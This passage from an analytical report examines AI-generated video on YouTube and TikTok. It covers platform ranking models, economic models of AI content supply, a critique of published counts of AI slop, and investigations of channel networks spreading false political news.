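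Zou and Xu's model also gives every new video an equal test, which real platforms don't have to do. Pinterest, where people save and share images and videos, gets too many new items to try them all. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe how it picks the promising ones. A model predicts an item's engagement rate, α, from the content itself and from information about it outside Pinterest. After n showings and e positive responses, the item's score is

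score = (αN + e) ÷ (N + n)

Here N is the weight of the prediction, not the number of new items. Suppose the model predicts 2 percent for one item and 6 percent for another, and N is 100. The second item ranks higher before anyone has seen either. If the first item then gets six positive responses in 100 showings, its score rises to 4 percent. Pinterest stops testing an item once it has enough positive responses, or once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement is too low.

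The prediction uses no viewer attention, so it provides information that Zou and Xu's bound leaves out. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that their changes since 2024 increased showings of new material by 350 percent, and that the number of successful content providers nearly doubled in a year. But Pinterest measures success by engagement, so material designed to attract clicks could do well there too.

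A channel's record can also help a platform decide which videos to test. YouTube says it judges each video on fresh data, but that frequent uploads that don't appeal to viewers can hurt a channel over time. Using the record works against a farm with hundreds of failed videos, but is less effective against an operator who opens a new account or buys an established one. It also leaves talented beginners with nothing to rely on. Zou and Xu expect that platforms under pressure will protect accounts that already attract advertisers, and that more newcomers will go unnoticed as a result.

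In the model, all new videos compete with one another, but farms making similar videos may take views from each other first. Shi and colleagues found signs of this. After AI uploads rose, the typical new AI video was shown to fewer people, and more AI videos were shown ten times or fewer. They found no such pattern for human-made videos. Viewers kept watching videos for about as long as before.

Makers who used AI compensated by making more videos. Over two months, a typical one made four more than a comparable maker who didn't use AI, and both got about the same total views. The study counted only videos made with the platform's own AI tool, and such timing patterns don't prove cause. Supply in the channel also stayed well below three times its original level, so the results can't show what would happen past the point where Zou and Xu expect trouble.

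Evidence from an art site is less reassuring for human makers. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art, after the AI image generator NovelAI came out in October 2022. AI soon accounted for 22 percent of illustrations but only 4 percent of comics, which need characters that look the same from panel to panel. The economists therefore compared illustrators who didn't use AI with comic artists. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists' uploads, and viewers bookmarked each illustration less. So human makers can lose attention long before AI material triples the supply. However, Pixiv is not a video feed, and the study did not measure the quality of the lost illustrations.

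### Machine screening and human judges

Zou and Xu think that having AI review videos before people watch them would help only partly. They distinguish service-type content, which people watch to meet a need, from work-type content, which people enjoy for its own sake. Service-type content only has to be good enough, so a pass-or-fail verdict is sufficient, and that takes one bit of information. Sorting work-type content into K levels of quality takes about log₂ K bits, or three bits for eight levels, and Zou and Xu believe machines can't supply that information. Screening would remove garbage but still admit any number of adequate explainers. It also costs money for each video and does nothing to keep good creators whose income is shrinking.

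Their alternative is the "BoLe system", named after an ancient Chinese judge of horses. Machines and entry rules would check service-type content, trusted people would choose work-type content, and algorithms would distribute what those people chose. The writing platform Medium introduced something similar in 2023, with editors nominating stories and staff making the final decision. WeChat invited Zou to take part in a closed test of such a scheme in October 2026.

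Zou and Xu did not test their claim about what machines can judge. Pinterest's models already give graded scores, but they predict engagement, not quality. Expert attention is also scarce, so the judges would still need a shortlist. Entry rules can help shorten the list by limiting N directly. In September 2023, Amazon limited accounts on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. A similar cap on videos would slow a farm with one account much more than a farm with dozens.

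### Two economic models that disagree

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, leaves quality out altogether. Viewers like AI and human work equally but have different tastes, even within a subject as narrow as a dog playing with a tennis ball. A maker can produce an item by hand, at a cost, to suit a particular taste. The alternative is an AI item that costs nothing but lands somewhere at random. An item's income is

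income = (1 − γ) × (p ÷ q)^α

where γ is the platform's share, p is how common the taste is among viewers, q is how common that kind of item is, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, an item earns four times as much where p ÷ q is 4 as it does where p ÷ q is ¼.

In Chaimanowong's model, AI systems make some kinds of item more often than others. Without intervention, most makers use AI, so the styles AI produces most often become overcrowded and other tastes are underserved. Total engagement falls, which also hurts the platform. Chaimanowong's remedy is a flat bonus for every item whose income passes a threshold. Items in crowded styles earn too little to qualify, so the bonus encourages people to make what AI rarely produces, and the platform needs no AI detector. YouTube's new threshold of 10 million views for Shorts income applies to a whole channel instead, so a channel can reach it with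 many weak videos.

In the model, each maker produces at most one item. AI changes the mix of content, but the model leaves out content farms that flood a platform by uploading hundreds of videos.

Volume is central in the model by Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*. AI work is cheap but cannot rise above a certain quality, and a larger amount of it makes everything harder to find. A consumer's benefit from an item is

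benefit = θ × quality − price − β ln(1 + ηD)

where θ is how much the consumer cares about quality, D is the volume of AI content, β is the consumer's sensitivity to the clutter and η sets the scale. The least skilled makers leave the market, those in the middle switch to AI and the most skilled continue by hand. Nobody makes work slightly better than AI's best, because the small gain in quality doesn't cover the cost of human labor.

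When β is 0.5, society as a whole gains as AI content grows. At higher values, the gains eventually turn into losses, and from about 2.5 upward, further growth causes a sharp decline. Zhang and Zhang propose a tax on the volume of AI output. Some of the gains in their model come from lower prices, but people who watch ad-funded videos already pay nothing. Zhang and Zhang also ran a simulation in which some human creators survive, but they chose its parameters to produce that outcome.

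The fixed quality limit is also a strong assumption. In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025), the same two researchers, Zhang and Zhang, assumed that AI replaces labor in low-quality work but complements it in high-quality work. Zou and Xu's production fits this second assumption better, since their team uses AI to make carefully checked videos much faster.

The models imply different outcomes for an excellent human-made documentary on Roman concrete. In Zhang and Zhang's 2026 model, it survives because consumers can recognize its quality and will pay for it. In Zou and Xu's model, it can fail an early test and never reach those consumers, even though they might love it. In Chaimanowong's model, its income depends on how many other videos serve the same taste.

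The Pixiv results fit Chaimanowong's account of crowding fairly well. Illustrators' uploads and bookmarks fell most for the series and characters that AI users posted most often. Kim and colleagues also found that the 15 percent of illustrators most exposed to AI moved away from the tags common on AI images and drew characters from a wider range of series.

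## Counts of AI-made video on the platforms

How soon cheap video could overload a platform depends on how much of it people already upload. Researchers, journalists and companies have counted AI-made videos among uploads, on lists of popular channels, in search results and in the feeds of new accounts. These counts measure different things. For example, if AI videos made up 5 percent of uploads but the feed showed each one four times as often as a non-AI video, they would make up about 17 percent of what people saw.

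### Kapwing's list of trending channels

The most widely quoted figures come from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, published in November 2025 with data from October. Kapwing took the 100 top trending YouTube channels in each country from the statistics site Playboard and identified the AI slop channels by hand. It defines slop as careless, low-quality material generated automatically and distributed to farm views and subscriptions or to sway political opinion. Primetimer's *AI slop now makes up for 20% of all videos* reports that Kapwing judged 278 of about 15,000 channels, just under 2 percent, to be slop, and that these channels together had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated income of $117 million a year.

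Kapwing's count depends on a judgment about which videos are careless, and Kapwing doesn't mention a second coder or a written test for carelessness. Weedon and colleagues describe a study of written slop by Chantal Shaib's team at Northeastern University. In that study, professional editors' verdicts were partly subjective, and automated tools couldn't reliably reproduce them.

A list of trending channels also leaves out failures, so the 2 percent is a share of successful channels and is weak evidence about YouTube as a whole. National totals can depend on one or two popular channels. Spain had only eight slop channels on its list, compared with Pakistan's 20, but Spain's had the most subscribers of any country, 20.2 million. One channel of quizzes about Jesus had 5.9 million of them. South Korea's 11 channels had the most views, 8.45 billion, and nearly a quarter of those went to one channel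 in which cute pets defeat wild animals.

The most viewed channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, shows a realistic monkey in human situations. Its videos, like the pet videos, are visual jokes rather than narrated explainers, so the 63 billion views don't measure the audience for synthetic narration.

Kapwing sells video-editing software that includes AI generation tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject and in defining the problem as careless use of AI rather than AI itself. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* gives NeoMam Studios, a content-marketing agency, joint credit for a chart from the study. Research of this kind is partly a way to attract press coverage. But Kapwing names the leading channels in the study, so others can check how it classified them.

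A few months earlier, the Guardian had used Playboard's data to analyze figures for July 2025. As quoted by Kapwing, it found that nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing YouTube channels worldwide showed only AI-generated content. According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube’s AI slop problem and how marketers can compete*, the list had 100 channels, and the AI ones featured zombie footballers, cat soap operas and babies trapped in space. The result therefore rests on about nine channels. A ranking by growth also favors new channels and can be manipulated. Stanusch and colleagues mention a similar top ten for May 2025, in which four channels used AI material in every video, and note that some of the channels showed signs of artificially inflated growth.

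### Where the income estimates come from

Kapwing took its income figures from Social Blade, a site that tracks public channel statistics but has no access to YouTube's payment data. Social Blade multiplies a channel's recent views by an assumed rate. It has long used a range of $0.25 to $4 per 1,000 views, and Kapwing took the midpoint, $2.125. At that rate, Kapwing's estimate of $4,251,500 a year for the monkey channel corresponds to 2 billion views a year. The same views would bring in $500,000 at the bottom of the range and $8 million at the top.

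Even the lowest figure may be too high. Khan estimates that Shorts earn $50 to $200 per million views, so 2 billion views would earn only $100,000 to $400,000. An Indian audience would probably lower the rate further. Social Blade also can't confirm that a channel is in the YouTube Partner Program.

The $117 million income estimate covers one year, while the 63 billion views cover each channel's whole life, so dividing one by the other, which gives $1.86 per 1,000 views, does not produce a valid RPM. For example, a channel with 300 million lifetime views, 100 million of them in the past year, would have an estimated yearly income of $200,000 at an assumed rate of $2 per 1,000 views. Dividing that income by all 300 million views gives 67 cents, a third of the assumed rate. The result also changes with the view count used. Search Engine Journal lists the monkey channel's estimated $4.25 million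 with 2.4 billion views, which gives $1.77 per 1,000, while the 2.07 billion views in Kapwing's report give $2.05. Even if the periods matched, the result would only be the rate Social Blade assumed.

The estimates are more useful for comparing channels, since the same rate applies to all of them. The Decoder reports that the top ten slop channels earned an estimated $33.6 million a year. These channels make up less than 4 percent of the group but earn 29 percent of its estimated income, so income among successful AI channels appears to be about as uneven as it is elsewhere on YouTube.

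### The first 500 videos on a new account

For a second test, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts it was shown. It judged 104 of them, or 21 percent, to be AI-generated. It also judged 165, or 33 percent, to be "brainrot", meaning compulsive and nonsensical video that seems to wear down the viewer's mind. Brainrot is often made with AI, but not always, so the 33 percent is not a measure of AI-made video. The two percentages also can't be added, because Kapwing doesn't say how many videos belonged to both groups.

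The 500 Shorts were not a random sample, because a feed reacts to its user, so the 21 percent figure does not have the margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points that a random sample would give it. The first 16 Shorts included no AI slop or brainrot. If each Short had an independent 21 percent chance of being AI-made, 16 in a row without any would happen only about 2 percent of the time. The Decoder reports that the proportion climbed steadily after that. The tester may have contributed to the rise, because watching a video longer to check whether it is AI-made sends the platform much the same signal as enjoying it.

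One account can show that YouTube served this much AI video to a newcomer on one occasion, but not how much newcomers see on average. Regular users' feeds also depend on what they have watched before. Primetimer's title, which puts slop at 20 percent of "all videos", is wrong. Researchers could test this better by opening many accounts in several countries, scrolling through each feed by a fixed rule and reporting how much the results varied between accounts.

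In May 2026, Kapwing repeated the exercise on TikTok for *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Kapwing classed 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59 percent, as slop, although one heading on the page reads "one in three". It concludes that TikTok serves new users nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but it compared only one account on each platform, seven months apart, and the coding rule seems to have changed. The TikTok study counted every video with obvious AI visuals, however carefully made, along with low-quality compilations that had clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers.

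### Search results and hashtags

Of these counts, the one by Stanusch and colleagues has the most careful hand coding. In June 2025, they searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags on Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the pope, health and history, using new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. They chose search results because these depend less on a user's history than feeds do. Two people independently coded the top 30 results for each search without seeing any AI labels or descriptions. They disagreed on about 10 percent of the items at first and about 4 percent later, and settled each case by discussion.

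On TikTok, 183 of 720 results (25 percent) contained AI imagery on June 16, and 161 of 690 (23 percent) did on June 26. The Instagram figures are much lower but inconsistent. The text gives about 4.9 percent, while the country totals add up to 19 of 690 results, or 2.8 percent. The same video could appear in several searches, and about 31 percent of the TikTok results were duplicates.

The share of search results containing AI imagery varied widely by topic and language. For history, it ranged from 18 to 40 percent, depending on the country and day. On June 26, more than half the results for the Polish word for pope contained AI imagery. The Spanish word, "papa", also brings up videos about fathers, because "papá" means "dad", so Spain's low figure may reflect the translation more than the amount of AI video in Spanish.

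Kapwing's TikTok study looked at 10,742 videos featured on popular hashtag pages. It classed 35 percent of science and education videos as slop, and 33.5 percent of history videos, which is in line with the earlier range. In fitness, music and fashion, the share was below 2 percent. Videos about the Roman Empire or the inside of the body need images that nobody can film, whereas fitness instructors can film themselves with a phone.

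The two studies differ more on health. Kapwing classed 33.8 percent of health videos as slop, while earlier health searches by Stanusch and colleagues returned 3 to 17 percent AI imagery, depending on the country and day. The gap could come from differences in date, choice of hashtags or coding rule, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers French, Polish, Slovak and Spanish posts from October 2025. Researchers searched six platforms for about 100 keywords per language on five topics, including health and migration. They sampled 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Fact-checkers found AI images or video in 24 percent of the misinformation posts on TikTok and 19 percent of those on YouTube.

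Those percentages are shares of the misinformation posts, not of all posts. Misinformation made up about 25 percent of the TikTok sample and 12 percent of the YouTube sample, so misinformation with AI visuals was roughly 6 percent of what people saw on these topics on TikTok and 2 percent on YouTube. The fact-checkers didn't look for AI in accurate posts, so the study can't give a total for AI video.

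### Children's videos

The highest shares come from children's videos. The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. The Star republished the investigation as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). Over several weeks, reporters watched popular channels such as CoComelon and Ms Rachel, then scrolled through recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after a CoComelon song, more than 40 percent of the videos appeared to contain AI visuals. That figure covers only the one session, though reports of the investigation sometimes apply it to the whole review. The Times published no overall share.

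Kapwing classed 1,147 of 2,000 children's videos on TikTok, or 57.4 percent, as slop. That share depends on which hashtags it sampled. Under #cartoonkids, 97 of the 100 videos it checked were slop, compared with about one in ten under #babytok, where parents post videos of their own babies.

Much of this material is songs and animation. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, makes sing-alongs with animated animals. She told the Times that AI videos for children had become her full-time job. Such a channel may well use synthetic voices, but counts of AI-made visuals don't measure this.

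### Counting everything people upload

To find the share of uploads that are AI-made, researchers need a sample that no recommendation or search system has filtered. Steel, Ruths and colleagues built one for TikTok. Every post has an identification number that encodes its creation time, and they worked out the pattern well enough to try every possible number for a given moment. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) reports collecting over 99 percent of the accessible posts from one hour in April 2024, and from one minute of every hour across a day, and estimates that people created 269 million posts that day.

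In the day-long sample, 0.5 percent of posts carried TikTok's AI-generated tag, which covers images, video, audio and filters and can be applied by either the user or TikTok. The researchers also found AI posts without the tag, so the figure is a minimum. By the time they collected the data, more than half the posts from the sampled hour were inaccessible because users had deleted them or made them private, or TikTok had hidden them or was reviewing them. The 0.5 percent excludes any spam among those posts.

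The average post in the day-long sample had about 2,200 views. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* describes 354 TikTok accounts whose 43,000 or so posts, nearly all AI-made, had 4.5 billion views, an average of more than 100,000 per post. These figures don't show that AI makes a post nearly 50 times as popular, because AI Forensics looked for conspicuous accounts, while Steel and colleagues collected everything, including videos that almost nobody watched.

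Platforms could provide much better figures from their own records. Shi and colleagues used such records to get their figure of 30 percent for one channel of a Chinese platform.

A count of generated clips is a less direct measure of what people watch, because many clips never leave the user's account and a single long video can use dozens of them. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that people will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion AI clips in 2026. They collected Sora's public feed for 54 days, monitored a counter on the website of the video service HeyGen and added figures disclosed by six other providers, including Grok Imagine, which accounts for about 3.8 billion clips. The estimate leaves out videos whose pictures come from code or stock footage, as is common in narrated explainers.

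### The missing count of synthetic narration

Nearly all of these studies identify AI video by its images. Their counts therefore include many videos with no narrator and miss those in which a synthetic voice reads an AI-written script over real footage. Some of the accounts that Stanusch and colleagues found put AI-narrated stories over a mixture of stock, found and synthetic images, but their count covered only the images. In one YouTube video from Science Feedback's sample, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" claims that honey raises testosterone. The fact-checkers could count this video because she is visible, but the same claim read by an unseen synthetic narrator over stock footage of beehives would not have counted as AI.

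A few studies cover sound but give no separate figure for it. The Times used an AI detector on the voices and music in some videos. TikTok's tag includes audio, and Kapwing's rule for TikTok includes compilations with AI voiceovers. No published study appears to have run speech detectors on a large sample of platform videos.

The methods for such a study exist. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for drawing random samples from YouTube and TikTok. In *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center did the equivalent for text by running a detector over random samples of webpages. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of them as of July 2026, after a rise that began in late 2022.

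A study of AI narration would need two samples, one of all uploads and one weighted by views, because most uploads have small audiences. Software would first have to separate speech from music and set aside videos without speech. Researchers would then test the synthetic-speech detector on recordings whose origin they know, in every language they cover and after the audio compression that platforms apply. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that every detector labels some genuine speech as fake and that detectors have trouble with speech from unfamiliar types of generators.

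Both errors change the estimate, but researchers can correct for them if they know the error rates. If f is the share of videos the detector flags, r is its recall (the share of synthetic voices it catches) and w is the share of genuine voices it wrongly flags, then

true share = (f − w) ÷ (r − w)

Suppose the detector flags 12 percent of 10,000 narrated videos. The true share depends heavily on error rates that researchers may not know precisely:

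| Synthetic voices caught | Genuine voices wrongly flagged | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 8% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 5% | 12.7% |

With 10,000 videos, sampling error would shift the flagged share by only about 0.6 percentage points either way, so a larger sample would help much less than a better-tested detector. The last row shows the likely situation after a new voice generator becomes popular. A fall in recall from 90 to 60 percent would look like a fall in synthetic narration unless researchers kept retesting the detector.

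A synthetic voice also doesn't identify a content farm. TikTok can read captions aloud with a built-in function, and people use it on videos of their dogs. The study would have to record how often each channel posts, whether it earns money and whether other channels use the same scripts. It could then report how many videos have synthetic narration and how many of those come from farms.

### Evidence of growth

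The counts for TikTok are far apart:

| Date | Sample | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Nearly all accessible posts from 24 separate minutes | Posts tagged as AI | 0.5% |
| June 2025 | Top search results in three countries | AI imagery | 24% |
| October 2025 | Widely seen posts on five topics in four countries | Misinformation with AI visuals | 6% |
| May 2026 | First 500 videos on one new account | AI slop | 59% |

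The first and last rows aren't directly comparable, because the first is a minimum for all uploads, including those with no audience, and the last is what TikTok chose to show one account. Some of the hundredfold difference between them is surely growth, since video generators improved a great deal in those two years, but these figures can't show how much.

TikTok's own labels give a slightly better indication. According to Kapwing, TikTok had labeled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. If the missing posts were like the rest, there were about 1.3 million tagged posts a day in April 2024, and at that rate the total would have taken more than two and a half years to reach. The label had existed for only 26 months, since September 2023, so the daily number of labeled videos must have risen. But TikTok announced in May 2024 that it would start labeling some AI content automatically,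 which would raise the total even if people posted no more AI video than before.

Science Feedback measured the AI share of misinformation only once, though it calls the result a sign of "rapid growth". Stanusch and colleagues measured the AI share in their study twice, ten days apart, and found a slight fall. Counting the same platform the same way a year later would settle whether the share is growing, but outside researchers have not published such a comparison for AI video. Most of them can't get the data to do it properly. Science Feedback asked all six platforms for random samples, and only LinkedIn provided one.

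In these counts, AI visuals were common in TikTok search results for popular subjects in June 2025, and some AI channels on YouTube had passed 2 billion views each by October. The counts don't show what share of viewing time goes to AI video, or whether synthetic narration has grown faster than AI pictures.

Platforms also remove channels, so a repeat of Kapwing's count could find fewer AI channels even if people had started more of them. The Express Tribune's *YouTube cracks down, deletes 4.7b views of AI spam videos* (2026) reports that 16 of the channels Kapwing had listed were gone by January 2026, and Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* puts Google's removals at 130,000 in six months.

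## Investigations of channel networks

Kapwing and others who counted channels treated each one as separate, although one person may run dozens. Some investigators instead look for channel clusters, groups that one operator or script appears to run. Three detailed investigations from 2026 all concern political news, where a false story is easier to disprove than a wrong date in a history video and more likely to interest a reporter.

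### War news in English and Russian

On January 2, 2026, a YouTube channel called Expert News posted a video saying that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. No such thing had happened. Expert News was one of 26 channels in DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, which the Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, published on March 23. DFRLab doesn't explain how it first came across the channels, but it describes what linked them:

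- **Duplicate videos:** "Сила Слова360" ("Word Power 360") and "Главное Сейчас" ("Top Stories Now") had identical thumbnails, and some videos on the first channel still carried the second one's branding.
- **Names:** Many channels used variations of "news", "report" or "fact", in English or Russian.
- **Timing:** Several channels opened in waves in the spring and summer of 2025. Eight stopped posting at the same time and later started again together.
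- **Subjects:** Several channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then moved to Ukraine in parallel. Some later moved on to Iran.

The channels' names are weak evidence of a single operator, since anyone imitating a news outlet might put "news" in the name. Changes of subject could follow the headlines, although DFRLab points out that some channels stopped covering Armenia and Azerbaijan altogether. The wrong branding could come from theft, which is common in this trade. The shared pause is better evidence, because a thief who loses one source can copy from another and doesn't have to stop. But only eight channels paused together, so the 26 may have had more than one operator.

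DFRLab worked out the production process from the finished videos. On at least one channel, the descriptions still contained a language model's framing text and its suggestions for further edits. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels had AI-generated anchors behind digital news desks. Some banners had the garbled lettering typical of image models, and the thumbnails looked alike across channels, which suggests that they were made from templates.

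Many of the videos summarized real news. Others used the same tone and format to report invented events, such as strikes on military infrastructure in the Polish city of Rzeszów. DFRLab argues that accurate reports make viewers more likely to believe the false ones, but it didn't test this on viewers or report what share of the videos were false.

The 26 channels had 1,965,892 subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views. One channel had over a billion of those views, and the smallest had 13 subscribers. The oldest account dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects somebody turned the older accounts into content farms in 2025. Lifetime totals can include views from before such a change, so the "nearly two billion" in the title may greatly overstate the audience for AI-made war news.

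On the day DFRLab published, 23 of the 26 channels were still active. A few had disappeared during the research, but new ones with the same features had appeared. DFRLab saw ads on the videos but couldn't tell whether the operators received any of the money, since YouTube also runs ads on channels outside the Partner Program.

### Invented collapse in Democratic-run states

In August 2026, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) described another group of channels. The article is a secondhand account of *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia*, an investigation by the news site Semafor.

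In January, President Donald Trump posted two clips from a YouTube account called @MeganWright62 claiming that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California, which CNN found to be false. Over the following months, staff of Gavin Newsom, California's governor and a likely presidential candidate in 2028, pressed for the removal of hundreds of accounts. Some of the AI-narrated videos they objected to claimed that GM and Ford were closing plants in California, where neither company has had a factory for decades.

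Semafor examined several similar channels. One, New York Reports, had a video saying that Wells Fargo was leaving for Florida and taking $16 billion with it. Its script combined local news about a Wells Fargo branch closing in Iowa with a Bloomberg article about a large new office in South Florida. The video had nearly 300,000 views and 1,300 comments. Another video, with 90,000 views, said that Target had shut all its New York stores.

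The channels all used stock pictures and a narrator to tell stories about companies fleeing a Democratic politician. Semafor did not establish that one operator ran them all. Nobody responded at the Gmail address for New York Reports, and Semafor did not name anyone behind the channels in its article.

YouTube removed accounts under two rules. Newsom's office says it has worked with YouTube since January to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed through its "likeness protection" program. That program detects unauthorized use of a person's face, so the 700 are not a count of false news channels, although the office says many carried false or misleading material. After Semafor asked about New York Reports and several similar channels, YouTube removed them under its spam policy, which bans using automation to mass-produce repetitive videos with minimal changes.

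Neither rule depends on whether a video is true. A false story about Walmart that never shows Newsom's face would not break the first rule, and a channel that posts one false video a week, carefully varying each one, might not break the second.

### Ghost creators

Researchers Jeremy Carrasco and Mason Broxham, whose company Riddance AI tracks AI-made content, noticed that Semafor's August story had missed channels where real people read scripts that appeared to come from a language model. Their company had found about a dozen. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), published on September 2, reports the results of a joint investigation. In one video with more than 474,000 views, a presenter called "William" sat at his kitchen table and described a celebrity exodus from New York.

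These channels used actors instead of synthetic voices but otherwise worked much like synthetic-voice farms. TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts* reports the researchers' explanation that video models still struggle to produce a convincing person talking to the camera. A human face also avoids YouTube's automatic AI labels.

Careless mistakes helped the investigators link the channels. William's page of links led to a different presenter's channel, and videos of a presenter called "Omar" appeared on Julian News Report. Ten channels used the same piece of music. Riddance also compared 622 transcripts and, according to TNW, found 304 passages shared by Omar's and Julian's US channels.

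Shared phrases were weaker evidence that channels had the same operator. Seven channels used "here's the part that should stop you cold", and five used "not a rounding error". Unrelated people who give similar instructions to the same language model can get the same stock phrases. Whole shared passages and videos on the wrong channel are much harder to explain without a common operator.

The first lead to that operator came from the actor who played William. He told Semafor that he was a paid spokesperson and didn't know who was paying him, but that the broker was "Casgains". Casgains Academy was a finance channel that Caleb Chan had built up as a student at the University of Chicago. Tani then used a Google search to find a Casgains dashboard that tracked William's, Omar's and Julian's channels, among others, under the label "anti-Dem".

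Chan's company, Virelox, originally sold views to businesses. A client paid for a set of channels in popular formats, and Virelox hired "ghost creators" to read the scripts. Chan wrote in April that he had more than 106 YouTube accounts and wanted 300 by May. He also wrote that if 26 accounts posted the same hashtag within ten minutes, YouTube's algorithm would treat it as breaking news. He made these claims to advertise his own service, and nobody has checked them.

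One casting notice offered $26 per video, about 14 times the $1.80 assumed earlier for ten minutes of synthetic narration but little compared with a successful video's revenue. At AIR Media-Tech's median RPM of $2.30, about 11,300 views would cover the presenter's fee, and William's 474,000 views would bring in roughly $1,090. The whole cluster's 45 million views would be worth about $104,000 at the same rate, or $21,000 to $35,000 a month over three to five months, before costs and if YouTube paid the channels a share at all. Tani suggests that views on this scale can earn "tens or even hundreds of thousands a month", but the upper end would require a much higher RPM.

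The dashboard showed that viewers of the channel Victoria Foster were 85 percent American, 80 percent male, and 80 percent over 55. Most of the commenters were probably real people, according to Riddance, which found that many also commented on other right-leaning channels.

Most of the claims in the videos had some basis in real reporting, but the titles often did not. According to one title, New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking as Hilton deliberately shut down $800 million worth of hotels. The video contained no mention of panic, and its argument was almost the opposite of the title.

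After the article appeared, YouTube terminated the 13 channels named in it and seven related ones for spam, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). Removing the channels did not affect the dozens of TikTok accounts that had copied clips from their videos.

TNW concluded that catching the cluster took journalists, not software. That is true of these 20 channels, but Chan had complained on X of losing 95 percent of his channels in January, months before Semafor wrote about him. If he was telling the truth, YouTube or someone else had already stopped most of his earlier channels, and the investigators found some that survived or came later.

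### The trade in existing channels

An operator who loses channels can buy replacements that already have subscribers. *Chameleon Channels* tracked this trade through the ID that YouTube gives each channel, which stays the same when the owner changes the name and deletes the videos. The researchers counted a channel as repurposed if its new name and handle had no visible connection to the old ones and its description didn't mention its former identity.

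Their first sample came from Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts. Between October 2024 and March 2025, they collected 4,641 YouTube channels that owners had listed for sale, with a combined 823 million subscribers. The 1,024 channels that changed identity had 193 million subscribers. The typical channel changed its handle about a month after its owner listed it. The researchers usually couldn't confirm a sale, but 1,590 deals across all platforms had public prices, which averaged $731.

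The second sample shows how common the practice is outside the marketplace. The researchers randomly sampled about 1.4 million channels from Social Blade's index and recorded them around January 2025 and again in late March. In that time, 10,200 changed their handles, and a language model classified 3,584 of those as repurposed. After checking a tenth of the classifications by hand, the researchers estimated the true number at between 3,384 and 3,456, or about 0.25 percent of the sample. The repurposed channels had about 44 million subscribers. At the same rate, more than 160,000 of the 68 million channels in the index would have been repurposed in those three months.

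Most subscribers stayed after a channel changed identity, and the Fameswap channels kept gaining subscribers, on average, for the 12 weeks after the change. About 85 percent of all the listed channels still existed after 200 days, with no significant difference between those that had changed identity and those that hadn't.

AI-generated content was more common on repurposed channels:

| Channels with over 1,000 subscribers | Number | With AI-generated content | Odds of being repurposed if AI content is present |
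|---|---|---|---|
| Listed on Fameswap and repurposed | 1,024 | 11.2% | 3.2 times as high |
| Repurposed, from the random sample | 1,047 | 6.6% | 1.9 times as high |
| Not repurposed | 2,972 | 2.2% | Comparison group |

The last column comes from a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of AI content while holding a channel's age, upload pattern and subjects constant. A coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^β, so the study's coefficients of 1.156 and 0.628 become 3.2 and 1.9. On Fameswap, cryptocurrency and gambling had larger effects than AI content, multiplying the odds by 5.8 and 4.4, although *Chameleon Channels* calls AI content the strongest predictor of repurposing.

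The researchers identified AI content from titles, descriptions and owners' own disclosures, without watching the videos. They would therefore have counted a channel with an undisclosed synthetic narrator as having no AI content. The association does not show whether farms use AI to build channels for sale or buyers use it to fill channels they have bought. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers changed from AI-made videos about fun facts to political news.

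For anyone looking for content farms, AI content is a poor predictor of which channels will soon change identity. If 0.25 percent of channels do so in three months, doubling the odds raises that to only about 0.5 percent, so more than 99 percent of AI channels would keep their identity.

A recent YouTube experiment could make repurposing channels easier. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* that some channels facing termination for spam now get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos. Their owners can also delete everything and keep their subscribers, handle and monetization status. This gives creators who broke the rules by mistake another chance, but it also leaves a farm with an empty channel and a ready audience, which is what buyers on Fameswap look for.

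### Money or politics

Commercial and political operators can publish identical videos, but commercial operators should be more likely to drop a message once it stops attracting viewers. Payment records would be better evidence of an operator's motive, but investigators rarely see them.

Chan's channels are the clearest case of channels run for profit. He was selling views before he turned to politics, and he told Semafor that Virelox took no money from campaigns or political groups. A related channel, Felmon's Talk Show, attacked Trump until May, when fewer of its videos were drawing large audiences. A few weeks later, the actor who presented it was attacking Democrats on New York Reports. Chan denies any connection with New York Reports, so the actor may just have changed employers.

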